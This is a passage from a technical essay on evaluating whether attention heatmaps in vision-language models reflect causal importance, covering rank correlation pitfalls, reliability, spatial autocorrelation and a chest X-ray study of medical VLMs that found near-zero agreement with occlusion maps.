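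Sinks matter more when the two rankings agree only weakly on the other patches. Suppose attention and margin shift have a rank correlation of 0.20 over 246 patches, and the remaining ten are sinks that rank first by attention and last by margin shift. The correlation over all 256 patches is then 0.06. Ranking every sink last is close to a worst case on a signed map, because patches with negative shifts take the lowest ranks and a sink with no effect usually falls somewhere in the middle.

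### Why decisive patches count so little

If B's margin shift in the nine-patch example were 0.07 instead of 2.10, ρ would still be exactly 0, because B would still rank first. The gaps from 0.05 to 0.06 and from 0.06 to 2.10 each count as one rank.

Most of ρ therefore depends on patches that hardly affect the answer. With A and B unchanged, rearranging the seven shifts between 0.00 and 0.06 among patches C to I can move ρ anywhere from −0.53 to 0.40. Pearson's correlation of the original scores has the opposite weakness, because a single extreme patch can determine the result. Here it is 0.37, nearly all of it due to B.

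The problem gets worse as the grid gets larger. Suppose the attention and occlusion rankings have the same top $k$ patches, but in each ranking the order within the top $k$ and the order of the remaining patches are random. The table compares the average ρ in this case with the average in the earlier case, where the $k$ most attended patches are sinks and the rankings otherwise agree.

| $k$, out of 256 patches | Only the top $k$ agree | Everything agrees except $k$ sinks |
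|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

If the answer depends on a single patch, an attention map that ranks this patch first and is otherwise random has an expected ρ of 0.01. A question about a small nodule could produce such a map. The value looks like a failure, even though the map ranks the right patch highest. Jain and Wallace had a similar concern about irrelevant words in their text experiments, and an image usually has far more irrelevant patches than a sentence has irrelevant words.

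On a signed map, ρ can also miss a relation completely if attention is high on evidence both for and against the answer. Suppose five patches have margin shifts of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and attention weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. A plot of attention against margin shift is U-shaped, and ρ is 0 because it only measures how consistently a relation rises or falls.

### An unreliable causal map

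Noise in either ranking pulls ρ towards zero. The usual formula, which *Reliability and statistical power* traces back to Spearman, is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_{\text{attention}}\; r_{\text{causal}}},$$

where $r_{\text{attention}}$ and $r_{\text{causal}}$ are the reliabilities of the two maps. Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing, and is 1 if there is no noise. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes, explains the loss. A correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of both variables. Independent errors cancel out in the covariance on average, but they always increase the spread.

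Measurement error can greatly reduce a correlation. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* gives a made-up example in which 200 people's true scores on two tasks correlate at 0.71. With measurement error added, their observed scores correlate at only 0.41.

For VLMs, the causal map is usually the bigger concern. If its reliability is 0.10 and the attention map's is 1, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.13. A flat causal map could easily be this unreliable.

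Running the same test twice can't measure reliability, because the same model gives the same scores for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Something irrelevant has to change between runs. One option is to make the causal map again with a different fill, such as blur instead of grey, and correlate the two maps. Another is to shift the grid by half a patch, so that each original patch overlaps four new ones, and use the average of their scores as its second measurement. Averaging smooths the second map, so the two measurements are not strictly equivalent. Rewording the question would test the reliability of both the attention map and the causal map.

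The reliability estimate should also use Spearman's correlation. Suppose a second causal map of the nine patches again has a shift of about 2 for B but orders the others at random. Pearson's correlation between the two maps would be close to 1 because of B, while Spearman's would average 0.30, or 0.01 with 256 patches. The causal map would be almost useless as a complete ranking, even though it identifies the decisive patch very reliably.

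Dividing the observed ρ by the square root gives a rough estimate of the true correlation, because the formula assumes independent errors and fits ranks only approximately. Two fills can share errors. For example, if both stand out against a dark lung, both maps may exaggerate the importance of the same patches, and the reliability estimate will be too high. When reliability is close to zero, the correction can turn a trivial observed correlation into a large one, so it is better to report that the causal map is too unreliable for a comparison.

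Independent noise shrinks ρ toward zero but does not reverse its sign, so if the average over many images is clearly negative, noise in the causal map can't fully explain it.

### Averaging over images

A study computes ρ separately for each image and question, then averages the values. Pooling the patches of all images into one ranking would let differences between images affect ρ. For example, if the model depends more on some images than on others, every patch in those images could have a high margin shift, regardless of which patches the model attends to.

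Many researchers average with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Fisher averaging converts each ρ to $z$, takes the mean and converts it back. The transformation stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where correlations are squeezed together. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.50 and a Fisher average of 0.66. The transformation makes almost no difference near zero. For example, both averages of 0.10 and −0.20 are −0.05.

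*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri et al., 2026) uses this procedure to compare the attention of four image-captioning models with the eye movements of 49 people. It computes ρ for each person on each of 200 images, then averages each person's values across the images. To compare two models, it takes the difference in alignment for each image and randomly flips the signs of these differences 10,000 times, which shows how large an average difference chance alone would produce.

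The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty of an average. The investigator resamples the images with replacement and recomputes the average many times. The middle 95% of these averages forms a confidence interval. If several questions share an image or several images come from the same patient, the investigator should resample whole images or patients, because the individual results aren't independent.

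Sadanandan and Behzadan used 2,000 resampling rounds, and for the base version of MedGemma-4B, with 474 chest X-rays, the confidence interval for the average ρ was only 0.046 wide. If they resampled images, as is usual, this width implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 between images. Individual X-rays with a ρ of 0.2 or −0.3 would then have been common, even though the average was close to zero. Two models with the same average can therefore behave differently, and a histogram of the individual values would show whether attention is uninformative everywhere or informative on some questions and misleading on others.

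With hundreds of images, even a tiny average ρ can differ reliably from zero. A ρ of 0.10 means that the ranks in one map account for 1% of the variance of the ranks in the other. If the two scores have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, attention and occlusion order a random pair of patches the same way about 53% of the time at a ρ of 0.10 and 58% at 0.25, compared with 50% by chance.

### How much correlation chance produces

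Two unrelated rankings rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. If every ordering of the patches is equally likely, ρ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

For unrelated rankings of 256 patches, the standard deviation of ρ is 0.063, so about 95% of pairs have a ρ between −0.12 and 0.12. For an 8 × 8 grid of patches, the standard deviation is 0.126 and the range is roughly twice as wide.

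The formula assumes that the patches are independent, but neighbouring patches often show the same organ or object, and they have similar attention scores and margin shifts. Blurring the attention map or hiding overlapping blocks makes these values even more similar. In the extreme case where all four patches in each 2 × 2 block had the same attention score and the same margin shift, a 16 × 16 grid would contain only 64 independent pairs of values, and the standard deviation would be 0.126 instead of 0.063.

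MathWorld gives a more drastic example from a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about two unrelated random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Spearman's ρ between the two walks' positions varies widely from one pair of walks to the next, and it does not settle at zero however long the walks become.

The standard deviation of ρ across MedGemma's X-rays is 0.26, about four times what chance would produce if the patches were independent. Part of this spread may be real, with attention matching occlusion better on some images than on others. But chance could produce all of it if the grid held only as much information as about 16 independent patches, which is conceivable for two smooth maps. ρ for a single image therefore means very little without a better estimate of how much it varies by chance.

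Researchers who compare maps of the brain have the same problem. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, the similarity of nearby locations reduces the true degrees of freedom and amplifies spurious associations. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* reports that the correlation can be interpreted but an ordinary p-value can't, because the p-value depends on the number of locations, which may be a few regions or thousands of points. The same problem arises when software enlarges a heatmap. A 16 × 16 map stretched to 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and the formula would then give a standard deviation of 0.004, although the map contains no new information.

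The remedy is to generate unrelated maps that are as smooth as the real ones:

- *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* projected one brain map onto a sphere, rotated it randomly 10,000 times, and correlated each rotated copy with the other map. Neighbouring locations stay together, so the copies keep the smoothness of the original.
- *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) resamples the data while holding the similarity between neighbours constant. It opens with two spatial datasets that have a Pearson correlation of 0.493, for which the standard test gives a misleadingly low p-value. When applied to real data, the method showed that much of the apparent correlation was spurious.

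An investigator can shift the causal map across the grid, wrapping whatever leaves one side around to the other. A 16 × 16 map has 255 shifted copies. Wrapping joins opposite edges of the image, which can create an artificial boundary. Alternatively, the investigator can correlate each attention map with the causal maps of *other* images. If the correlation is just as high for these mismatched pairs, the two maps agree only on features that all the images share, such as the position of the chest on an X-ray.

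Similar neighbours are less of a problem for an average over many images. They make individual values vary more, but the bootstrap accounts for this because it resamples whole images. It doesn't correct for a layout that all the images share, so an average clearly above zero still needs the comparison with mismatched pairs.

### Earlier comparisons and what counted as agreement

Researchers used rank correlation to compare heatmaps before today's VLMs existed. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people blurred photographs, each with a question and its correct answer. Participants used the mouse to sharpen the regions that would help someone else answer the question. The researchers then compared these human maps with the attention of two neural networks on 1,374 question-image pairs.

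They scaled all the maps to 14 × 14 and ranked the cells. They preferred ranks because changing the softmax temperature can make attention look sharply focused or spread out without changing the order of the cells. Cells that people had left untouched were tied, so they added random noise of around $10^{-14}$ to break the ties and averaged over three trials. When the maps agree, this gives a slightly lower correlation than giving tied cells the same rank, because it orders the untouched cells randomly.

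Two other groups used the same human maps to evaluate a network that had no attention mechanism. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, made occlusion maps by covering each cell of a 16 × 16 grid with a grey patch and measuring the absolute change in the answer's probability. They also tried guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method. Selvaraju and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2016), tested their own method, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional network by their gradients and sums them to show which regions support an answer.

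| Map compared with the human maps | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM, network without attention | 0.136 |
| Occlusion, same network | 0.173 |
| Guided backpropagation, same network | 0.292 |
| Attention of the two attention networks | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Artificial map highlighting the centre of the image | 0.458 |
| Model of where people look without a question | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |

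Das and colleagues concluded that the networks did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. The central map does not depend on the image or the question, yet it correlated with the human maps much better than any of the networks did, because people tend to ask about things in the middle of a photograph. To control for this, they removed every human map that correlated positively with the central map. The networks' correlations fell to between 0.038 and 0.114, and the question-free model's fell to −0.063. This control is harsh, because the remaining human maps all avoid the centre and so penalize any method that favours it, even when the centre is relevant.

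These figures measure plausibility, since the reference maps come from people. Selvaraju and colleagues also measured faithfulness by comparing heatmaps with occlusion maps, as later studies did with attention in VLMs. On 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC, the average rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for a sharper version called Guided Grad-CAM. Three older methods scored between 0.168 (guided backpropagation) and 0.220.

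Guided backpropagation thus agreed with people better than Grad-CAM did, but agreed less well with occlusion. The two comparisons used different networks and tasks, so they aren't conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that a plausible map need not be faithful.

Selvaraju and colleagues took 0.254 as evidence that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. That is reasonable given the ranking of the methods, but the value is low. By the earlier arithmetic, two maps that agree on the most important tenth of the image and on nothing else would have a ρ of about 0.26. Weak agreement spread over the whole image could produce the same number. Selvaraju and colleagues did not report how well two occlusion maps of the same image agree, so it is unclear how high a perfect method could have scored. In an appendix, they compared masks of 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35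 based on the maps' appearance, as a good compromise between sharp and smooth.

*Bounded logit attention* (2021) repeated this kind of check on image classifiers. It used LIME to score each cell of a 7 × 7 grid from 1,000 occlusion patterns per image. On two datasets, the LIME scores had moderate rank correlations with both the attention trained to serve as an explanation and the heatmaps from Grad-CAM or its predecessor, CAM. On a third, the correlation was low for Grad-CAM and CAM but not for the trained attention. The same heatmap method can evidently look faithful on one set of images and unfaithful on another.

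The study by Christian and colleagues shows why a correlation needs a reference point. Their best model had a correlation of only 0.243 with people's eye movements, but two people looking at the same image for the same task agreed at just 0.272. Christian and colleagues describe the model as reaching 89% of the human upper bound. This is somewhat generous, because agreement between two people is the reliability of a single person's map. By the noise formula, a noise-free map of what people have in common could reach about $\sqrt{0.272} = 0.52$. The model reached less than half of that, which is still much better than 0.243 looks on its own.

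Two methods that measure the same thing well can have a correlation close to 1. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measured the effect of replacing activations in each layer of robot-control models, and compared it with a quick gradient-based estimate of that effect. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7, but 0.097 and not statistically significant in π0.5. Excluding instruction changes that involved directions raised the π0.5 correlation to 0.251. Even an estimate designed to approximate a causal effect can therefore have almost no correlation with it. Attention weights are not designed to approximate occlusion, so 0.97 is not a realistic standard for them.

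### Top-k overlap and deletion tests

People who look at a heatmap mostly want to know whether the highlighted regions are the important ones, and the order of the other 200 or so patches hardly interests them. Top-k overlap addresses this directly. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ most attended patches and $C_k$ the set with the largest margin shifts, the overlap is

$$\frac{|T_k \cap C_k|}{k}.$$

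With 256 patches and $k = 25$, two unrelated maps share an average of 2.4 of their top $k$ patches, or about 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 patches. As with ρ, the overlap varies more than this when neighbouring patches have similar scores.

The overlap depends heavily on $k$. In the nine-patch example, it is 0% for the top patch, 50% for the top two and 33% for the top three, and this last value is what we would expect by chance. A study should therefore choose $k$ in advance or report several values. Top-$k$ overlap also ignores the size of the effects. The two patches with the largest margin shifts are B (2.10) and F (0.06), but missing F lowers the overlap as much as missing B.

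Adding up the margin shifts of the most attended patches avoids that problem. In the example, A and B account for 91% of the total positive shift. The calculation needs no more model runs, but attention to redundant evidence adds nothing to the total.

A deletion test hides the most attended patches together and compares the fall in the answer margin with the fall from hiding the same number of random patches. If the effects in the example are additive, hiding A and B lowers the margin by 2.09, while hiding two random patches lowers it by 0.51 on average.

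| Measure for the nine-patch example | Attention map | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap of the top two | 50% | 22% |
| Share of positive shift in the two most attended patches | 91% | 22% |
| Fall in the margin when both are hidden | 2.09 | 0.51 |

The same attention map does very badly on the first measure and very well on the last two because it finds the decisive patch but doesn't order the others correctly. A doctor checking for a nodule needs only the decisive patch. The outline of an enlarged heart crosses dozens of patches, so the full ranking contains more of the relevant information.

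Deletion tests can detect redundant evidence if the hidden set includes all the copies. Neither ρ nor top-k overlap can do this with an ordinary occlusion map. However, deletion tests remove more of the image at once, so bias from the fill is a greater concern. Highly attended patches also often lie next to each other, and hiding one connected region can do more damage than hiding the same number of scattered patches, whatever the region contains. The random comparison should therefore use regions of a similar shape.

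The result also depends on how many patches the investigator hides. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) addressed this with a test that kept only the pixels above a given quantile of the heatmap, blacked out the rest, and measured the percentage of the original class score that remained. Repeating this for quantiles from 0 to 1 produced a curve for each of the two methods compared. Because both methods kept the same share of pixels at each point, neither could score higher merely by highlighting a larger area. The step-by-step deletion test that Izadi and colleagues used also avoids relying on a single number of patches.

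## The chest X-ray study that found correlations near zero

In *Attention Without Grounding*, published in July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked whether heatmaps from medical VLMs show the parts of a chest X-ray that determine the answer. They call a heatmap faithful only if the model uses the image and concentrates its attention on regions whose occlusion changes the prediction. None of the VLMs they tested met both conditions. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the average rank correlation between attention and occlusion ranged from −0.168 to +0.137.

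### Models trained to answer consistently

Several of the models came from Sadanandan and Behzadan's earlier work on rewording questions. For the benchmark *PSF-Med*, they collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). Between 3% and 37% of the paraphrases reversed the answer, depending on the VLM. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) includes an example in which MedGemma-4B was asked about the same X-ray in two ways. The model favoured "yes" by a margin of 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and "no" by a margin of 0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?"

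They tried to fix this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Their "targeted LoRA" adds these matrices only to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma, and their "full LoRA" adds them to all 34 layers. For a question, a paraphrase and the correct answer $y$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p)\right] + \lambda\left[-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)\right].$$

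Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probability distributions over "yes" and "no" for the two wordings, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term penalizes different answers to the two wordings, and the second penalizes wrong answers. With the first term alone, the model learned to say "yes" to everything, which gives both wordings the same answer.

With both terms, a paraphrase reversed the answer on 4.4% of 158 questions from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, down from 14.6%. The average change in the margin fell from 1.63 to 0.33, and accuracy hardly changed.

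The reason for choosing layers 15 to 19 is less convincing. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors down into many separate features, had identified one feature in layer 17. Removing that feature's contribution recovered an average of 45% of the lost margin across 158 reversed answers. *PSF-Med* reports that the feature responds to formal wording and is almost inactive for "Does this show X?", but *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* reports strong activity for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that formality is not what matters. Training layers 0 to 10 also stabilized the margin better than training layers 15 to 19.

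A model can also become consistent by ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore ran each question again with no image at all. Their counts for PadChest give the following percentages:

| Model | Some paraphrase changes the answer | Same answer without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, base | 81.7% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma-4B, targeted LoRA | 43.6% | 71.8% |
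| MedGemma-4B, full LoRA | 23.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-RAD, base | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-RAD, LoRA | 25.4% | 64.9% |

Within the MedGemma family, more consistent models had higher text-only agreement (last column). LLaVA-RAD showed the opposite pattern after fine-tuning, so consistency training does not always make a model less dependent on the image.

### The two maps

*Attention Without Grounding* tested the base, targeted and full versions of MedGemma, along with LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned the MedGemma variants on 500 examples and trained further versions on 12,000 examples covering several tasks to see whether more data would change the result.

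For MedGemma's attention map, the study averaged the weights from the last text token to the 256 visual tokens over all heads in layers 10 to 20. For the causal map, it hid one patch at a time and recorded the signed margin shift. This took 257 runs for each of 474 X-rays, or about 122,000 runs per variant. The study used 637 X-rays each for LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL. Because memory was limited, it used an 8 × 8 grid for Qwen3-VL, so each square covers four times as large a share of the image as a MedGemma patch.

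Each choice in the attention map could weaken its agreement with occlusion. The last token may get its image information through the question words. The average over heads includes many that don't affect the answer, and layers 10 to 20 include part of the first half of the network, where attention matched the evidence less well in Gemma 3 4B. So a low correlation is stronger evidence against this particular map, which is a common kind, than against attention weights in general.

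### Correlations on PadChest and VinDr-CXR

The table shows the average ρ between raw attention and signed margin shifts, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is an estimate of how much ρ varies between X-rays, calculated from the width of each interval. It again assumes that the bootstrap resampled whole X-rays.

| Model on PadChest | Average ρ | 95% interval | Estimated standard deviation between X-rays |
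|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 0.26 |
| Targeted LoRA, 500 examples | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 0.23 |
| Targeted LoRA, 12,000 examples | −0.115 | −0.136 to −0.095 | 0.23 |
| Full LoRA, 500 examples | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 0.24 |
| Full LoRA, 12,000 examples | −0.145 | −0.167 to −0.123 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 × 8 grid) | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 0.17 |
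| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.25 |

The average correlations for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL are all reliably below zero, so patches with more attention tended very slightly to support the answer less. Training on 24 times as much data did not change the sign. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that attention in these models "anti-correlates" with causal importance.

The evidence that attention does not track importance is stronger than the evidence that the two are inversely related. The correlation is weak on both datasets, and its sign differs between them. On VinDr-CXR, a dataset from hospitals in Hanoi, the average correlations were slightly positive, between +0.053 and +0.061.

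Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for fill effects by repeating the comparison with other fills, and found no positive ρ with any of them. They describe the reported value as a lower bound, which implies that the other fills gave values closer to zero. The check is good evidence against the objection that an unlucky fill hid a strong positive correlation, but weaker evidence that the correlation is negative.

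PadChest images may also cause a problem because they have 16 bits per pixel and the encoder expects 8. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) cut off the darkest and brightest 0.5% of values before converting the images. Base MedGemma then answered 78.7% of 861 PadChest questions correctly, compared with 42.3% of the same number in *Consistent but Dangerous*. Fine-tuning can't explain this gap, because the base model had none. If the conversion explains it, it could change occlusion maps too, since a model that gets little usable detail from the X-ray is unlikely to depend on the right patches.

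### What the average leaves out

For base MedGemma, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.26 across X-rays, so the average describes few individual X-rays. If the values are normally distributed, about 35% of X-rays have a positive ρ and only about 28% are within 0.1 of zero. Chance could account for much of this spread if the maps are smooth.

Real differences between X-rays may be smaller for Qwen3-VL. Its correlations have an estimated standard deviation of 0.17, but on an 8 × 8 grid, chance alone would produce 0.126 even if all 64 squares were independent. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.11 for real differences between X-rays, or less if neighbouring squares are similar. The average correlation of −0.117 may therefore describe many individual X-rays reasonably well.

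The question's wording is another source of variation. In base MedGemma, paraphrasing a MIMIC-CXR question changed the margin by 1.63 on average, probably far more than hiding most single patches does. If the paraphrase changes every run's margin by the same amount, the shifts and their ranking stay the same. But if it changes which evidence the model relies on, the causal map applies only to one wording, and another wording could produce a different ρ.

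### Why absolute shifts make the correlation more negative

Against absolute margin shifts, which Sadanandan and Behzadan used to compare heatmap methods, base MedGemma's correlation fell from −0.098 to −0.263. The likely reason is that its attention is low on patches that matter in either direction. An invented example with five patches shows how this works:

| Patch | Margin shift | Attention |
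|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.25 |
| E | −0.9 | 0.10 |

Patch A supports the answer most, patch E opposes it most, and both get little attention. A signed ranking puts them at opposite ends, so their effects on the correlation largely cancel and ρ is −0.3. An absolute ranking puts both at the top and is the exact reverse of the attention ranking, so ρ is −1.

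In MedGemma, the last token seems to attend most to patches that hardly affect the answer. Attention sinks would produce this pattern, especially if they lie in parts of the image that rarely contain evidence. The layout that all chest X-rays share could also produce it. If attention is usually higher at the edges, and hiding a patch usually changes the answer more in the middle, ρ will be negative on most X-rays, whatever the question.

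### Other ways of making the heatmap

Changing the heatmap method did not rescue the correlation. These are the average values of ρ against absolute margin shifts:

| Heatmap | Base | Targeted LoRA | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Gradient-times-attention | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
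| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

Rollout and gradient-times-attention did about as badly as raw attention. Winsor-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that combines several layers and caps extreme layer weights, had correlations closer to zero, and they were slightly positive in the fine-tuned models.

Integrated gradients doesn't use attention weights as its scores. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often black, and blends it gradually into the real image $x$, adding up how strongly the margin responds to each pixel along the way:

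$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients had the most negative correlation with occlusion in all three models. One would expect it to agree with occlusion better than attention does, because integrated gradients and occlusion both measure how the answer responds to the pixels. Jain and Wallace found that gradients had a similar advantage over attention in text models. The poor agreement in the X-ray study therefore isn't specific to attention, and some of it may come from the causal map or from how the methods treat X-rays.

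The baseline $x'$ used in integrated gradients is one possible cause. If $x'$ is black, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and always scores zero. But covering a dark region with a lighter fill changes its pixels a lot and may change the margin. The two methods would then disagree about dark regions regardless of what the model used. The fill check makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but it tested only occlusion, not the choice of baseline for integrated gradients.

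RISE is also an occlusion method. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran it on 200 X-rays with 320 random masks each, and its nearly uniform maps had a correlation of about 0.01 with the causal maps. Because both methods measure the effect of hiding patches, the low correlation most likely means that at least one of them gives little usable information about how the patches rank in importance, not that occlusion is unfaithful. The correlations for attention could be low for the same reason.

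### Radiologists' boxes and outlines

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had marked around findings on 637 PadChest X-rays. They measured how much each heatmap overlapped with the true box, then repeated the measurement with shifted and random boxes as controls. The controls matter because any heatmap that covers the middle of the chest will overlap with many boxes by chance. No VLM heatmap overlapped more with the true box than with the controls.

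On 643 X-rays from CheXlocalize, where radiologists had drawn the outlines of findings, they measured the attribution mass in mask. This is the share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the outline $M$:

$$\text{AMiM} = \frac{\sum_{i\in M} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

No method placed more than 22% of its mass inside the outlines in any VLM. Raw attention placed about 80% of its mass outside them, even after fine-tuning.

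The attention results in the earlier *PSF-Med* are close to chance, though they had seemed more encouraging. *PSF-Med* marked the most attended 10% of the image and measured how much of the box this area covered, so a random map would cover 10% on average. In 200 PadChest questions, MedGemma's attention covered 14.2% of the box when its answer stayed the same across every paraphrase and 8.4% when it did not.

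A heatmap that misses the radiologist's box is less plausible, but it is unfaithful only if the model relied on the box. An independent test suggests that models often don't. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked six VLMs, including MedGemma-4B, whether there was evidence of a finding that was present. When a model answered correctly, they used an image editor to remove the finding from the box and checked whether the answer changed to "no". They also edited the area outside the box and required the answer to stay the same.

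MedGemma-4B answered 2,657 questions on PadChest-GR, the part of PadChest with radiologists' boxes. It got 43.66% wrong, and another 49.19% of its answers were correct but failed at least one editing check. The remaining 7.15% were correct and causally tied to the box. The share of answers that met both conditions was 4.41% on VinDr-CXR and 19.86% on ImaGenome, a dataset built from MIMIC-CXR images.

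These shares probably understate how often the model used the marked region. The editor may fail to remove a finding convincingly, and a model biased toward answering "yes" may still do so after the evidence is removed. Xiong and colleagues also note that the filter may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. Even so, a radiologist's box is a poor stand-in for the evidence behind most of the model's answers.

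The few questions that passed the filter make a better test, because the box is known to matter to the model. The next table shows the heatmaps' precision, which is the percentage of the highlighted area that lay inside the box, averaged over the six models. The baseline is the precision of highlighting the whole image, which equals the average share of the image inside the box.

| Highlighted area | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
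|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Attention rollout | 12.7 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Attention from heads | 48.2 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| RISE | 50.4 | 14.2 | 33.8 |
| Occlusion | 60.3 | 22.1 | 44.0 |

Attention does better than the baseline on all three datasets, and occlusion does better still. On these questions, both kinds of map tend to put more weight on the region that drove the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention systematically avoids important patches. Some of attention's advantage may come from position, because findings are rarely at the edge of the image, so any map with more weight in the middle would also beat the baseline. Rollout falls far below the baseline, so following indirect paths seems to make the map worse here.

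The box sizes also affect how to read ρ. If a typical PadChest box covers 23% of the grid, it contains about 59 of the 256 patches. If an attention map and a causal map both ranked those patches first, with the order otherwise random, their average ρ would be 0.53. With the 8% typical of VinDr-CXR, it would be about 0.2. Unless the boxes in Sadanandan and Behzadan's sample were much smaller, agreement limited to a small region therefore can't fully explain the low ρ on PadChest, though redundancy still could.

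### CheXagent and the classifier controls

If every model fails a test, the test itself may be at fault, so Sadanandan and Behzadan used two image classifiers to check that their tests can detect success. They describe the classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as trained on chest X-rays. Both passed the tests that compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings, which shows that the marked regions can be found and that these tests can tell a focused heatmap from a diffuse one. They do not claim that classifiers are better in general, only that the procedure detects localized heatmaps when a model has learned to classify X-rays.

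They conclude from these controls that the fault lies in the VLMs' heatmaps, not in the evaluation. That conclusion is fair for the location tests. But they report no ρ between the classifiers' heatmaps and occlusion maps, so the rank correlation has no positive control. We therefore don't know whether a classifier with an accurate heatmap would have scored, say, 0.6 or 0.1 on the same X-rays.

Grad-CAM's average of 0.254 on everyday photographs is a rough guide to what to expect. If the classifiers had scored about the same, the VLMs would look clearly worse, but if the classifiers had also scored near zero, the test would have given low scores to heatmaps that were good by every other standard.

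The insertion test has a related problem. It adds the most highlighted regions first and measures how much the model's prediction gains. The classifiers, which serve as positive controls, gained only 0.024. That is no more than the upper bound for the VLMs, so the test can't show that the VLMs fail. Sadanandan and Behzadan count it among the independent tests that support their result, but the box and outline comparisons are much stronger evidence.

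Covering the marked region affected CheXagent more on VinDr-CXR X-rays, which resemble its training data, so at least one medical VLM depends on the right region under familiar conditions. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore claim only that heatmaps do not prove a model used the right evidence, and they allow that medical VLMs may still use it. They leave open whether models with a built-in component for marking the evidence would do better.

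### The positive correlation of LLaVA-RAD

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation on PadChest, +0.137, although it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that its occlusion effects are close to zero, so the correlation "ties two near-zero signals". They support this with the share of each map's mass inside the radiologist's box:

| Model | Causal map | Attention map |
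|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA (500) | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full LoRA (500) | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.005 | 0.066 |

Shrinking every margin shift by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so weak effects alone don't explain a positive ρ. If only noise remained, ρ would average about zero, but LLaVA-RAD's average is about 14 standard errors above that. Either its attention tracks small but real effects on the margin, or the attention and occlusion maps share a layout that recurs across X-rays.

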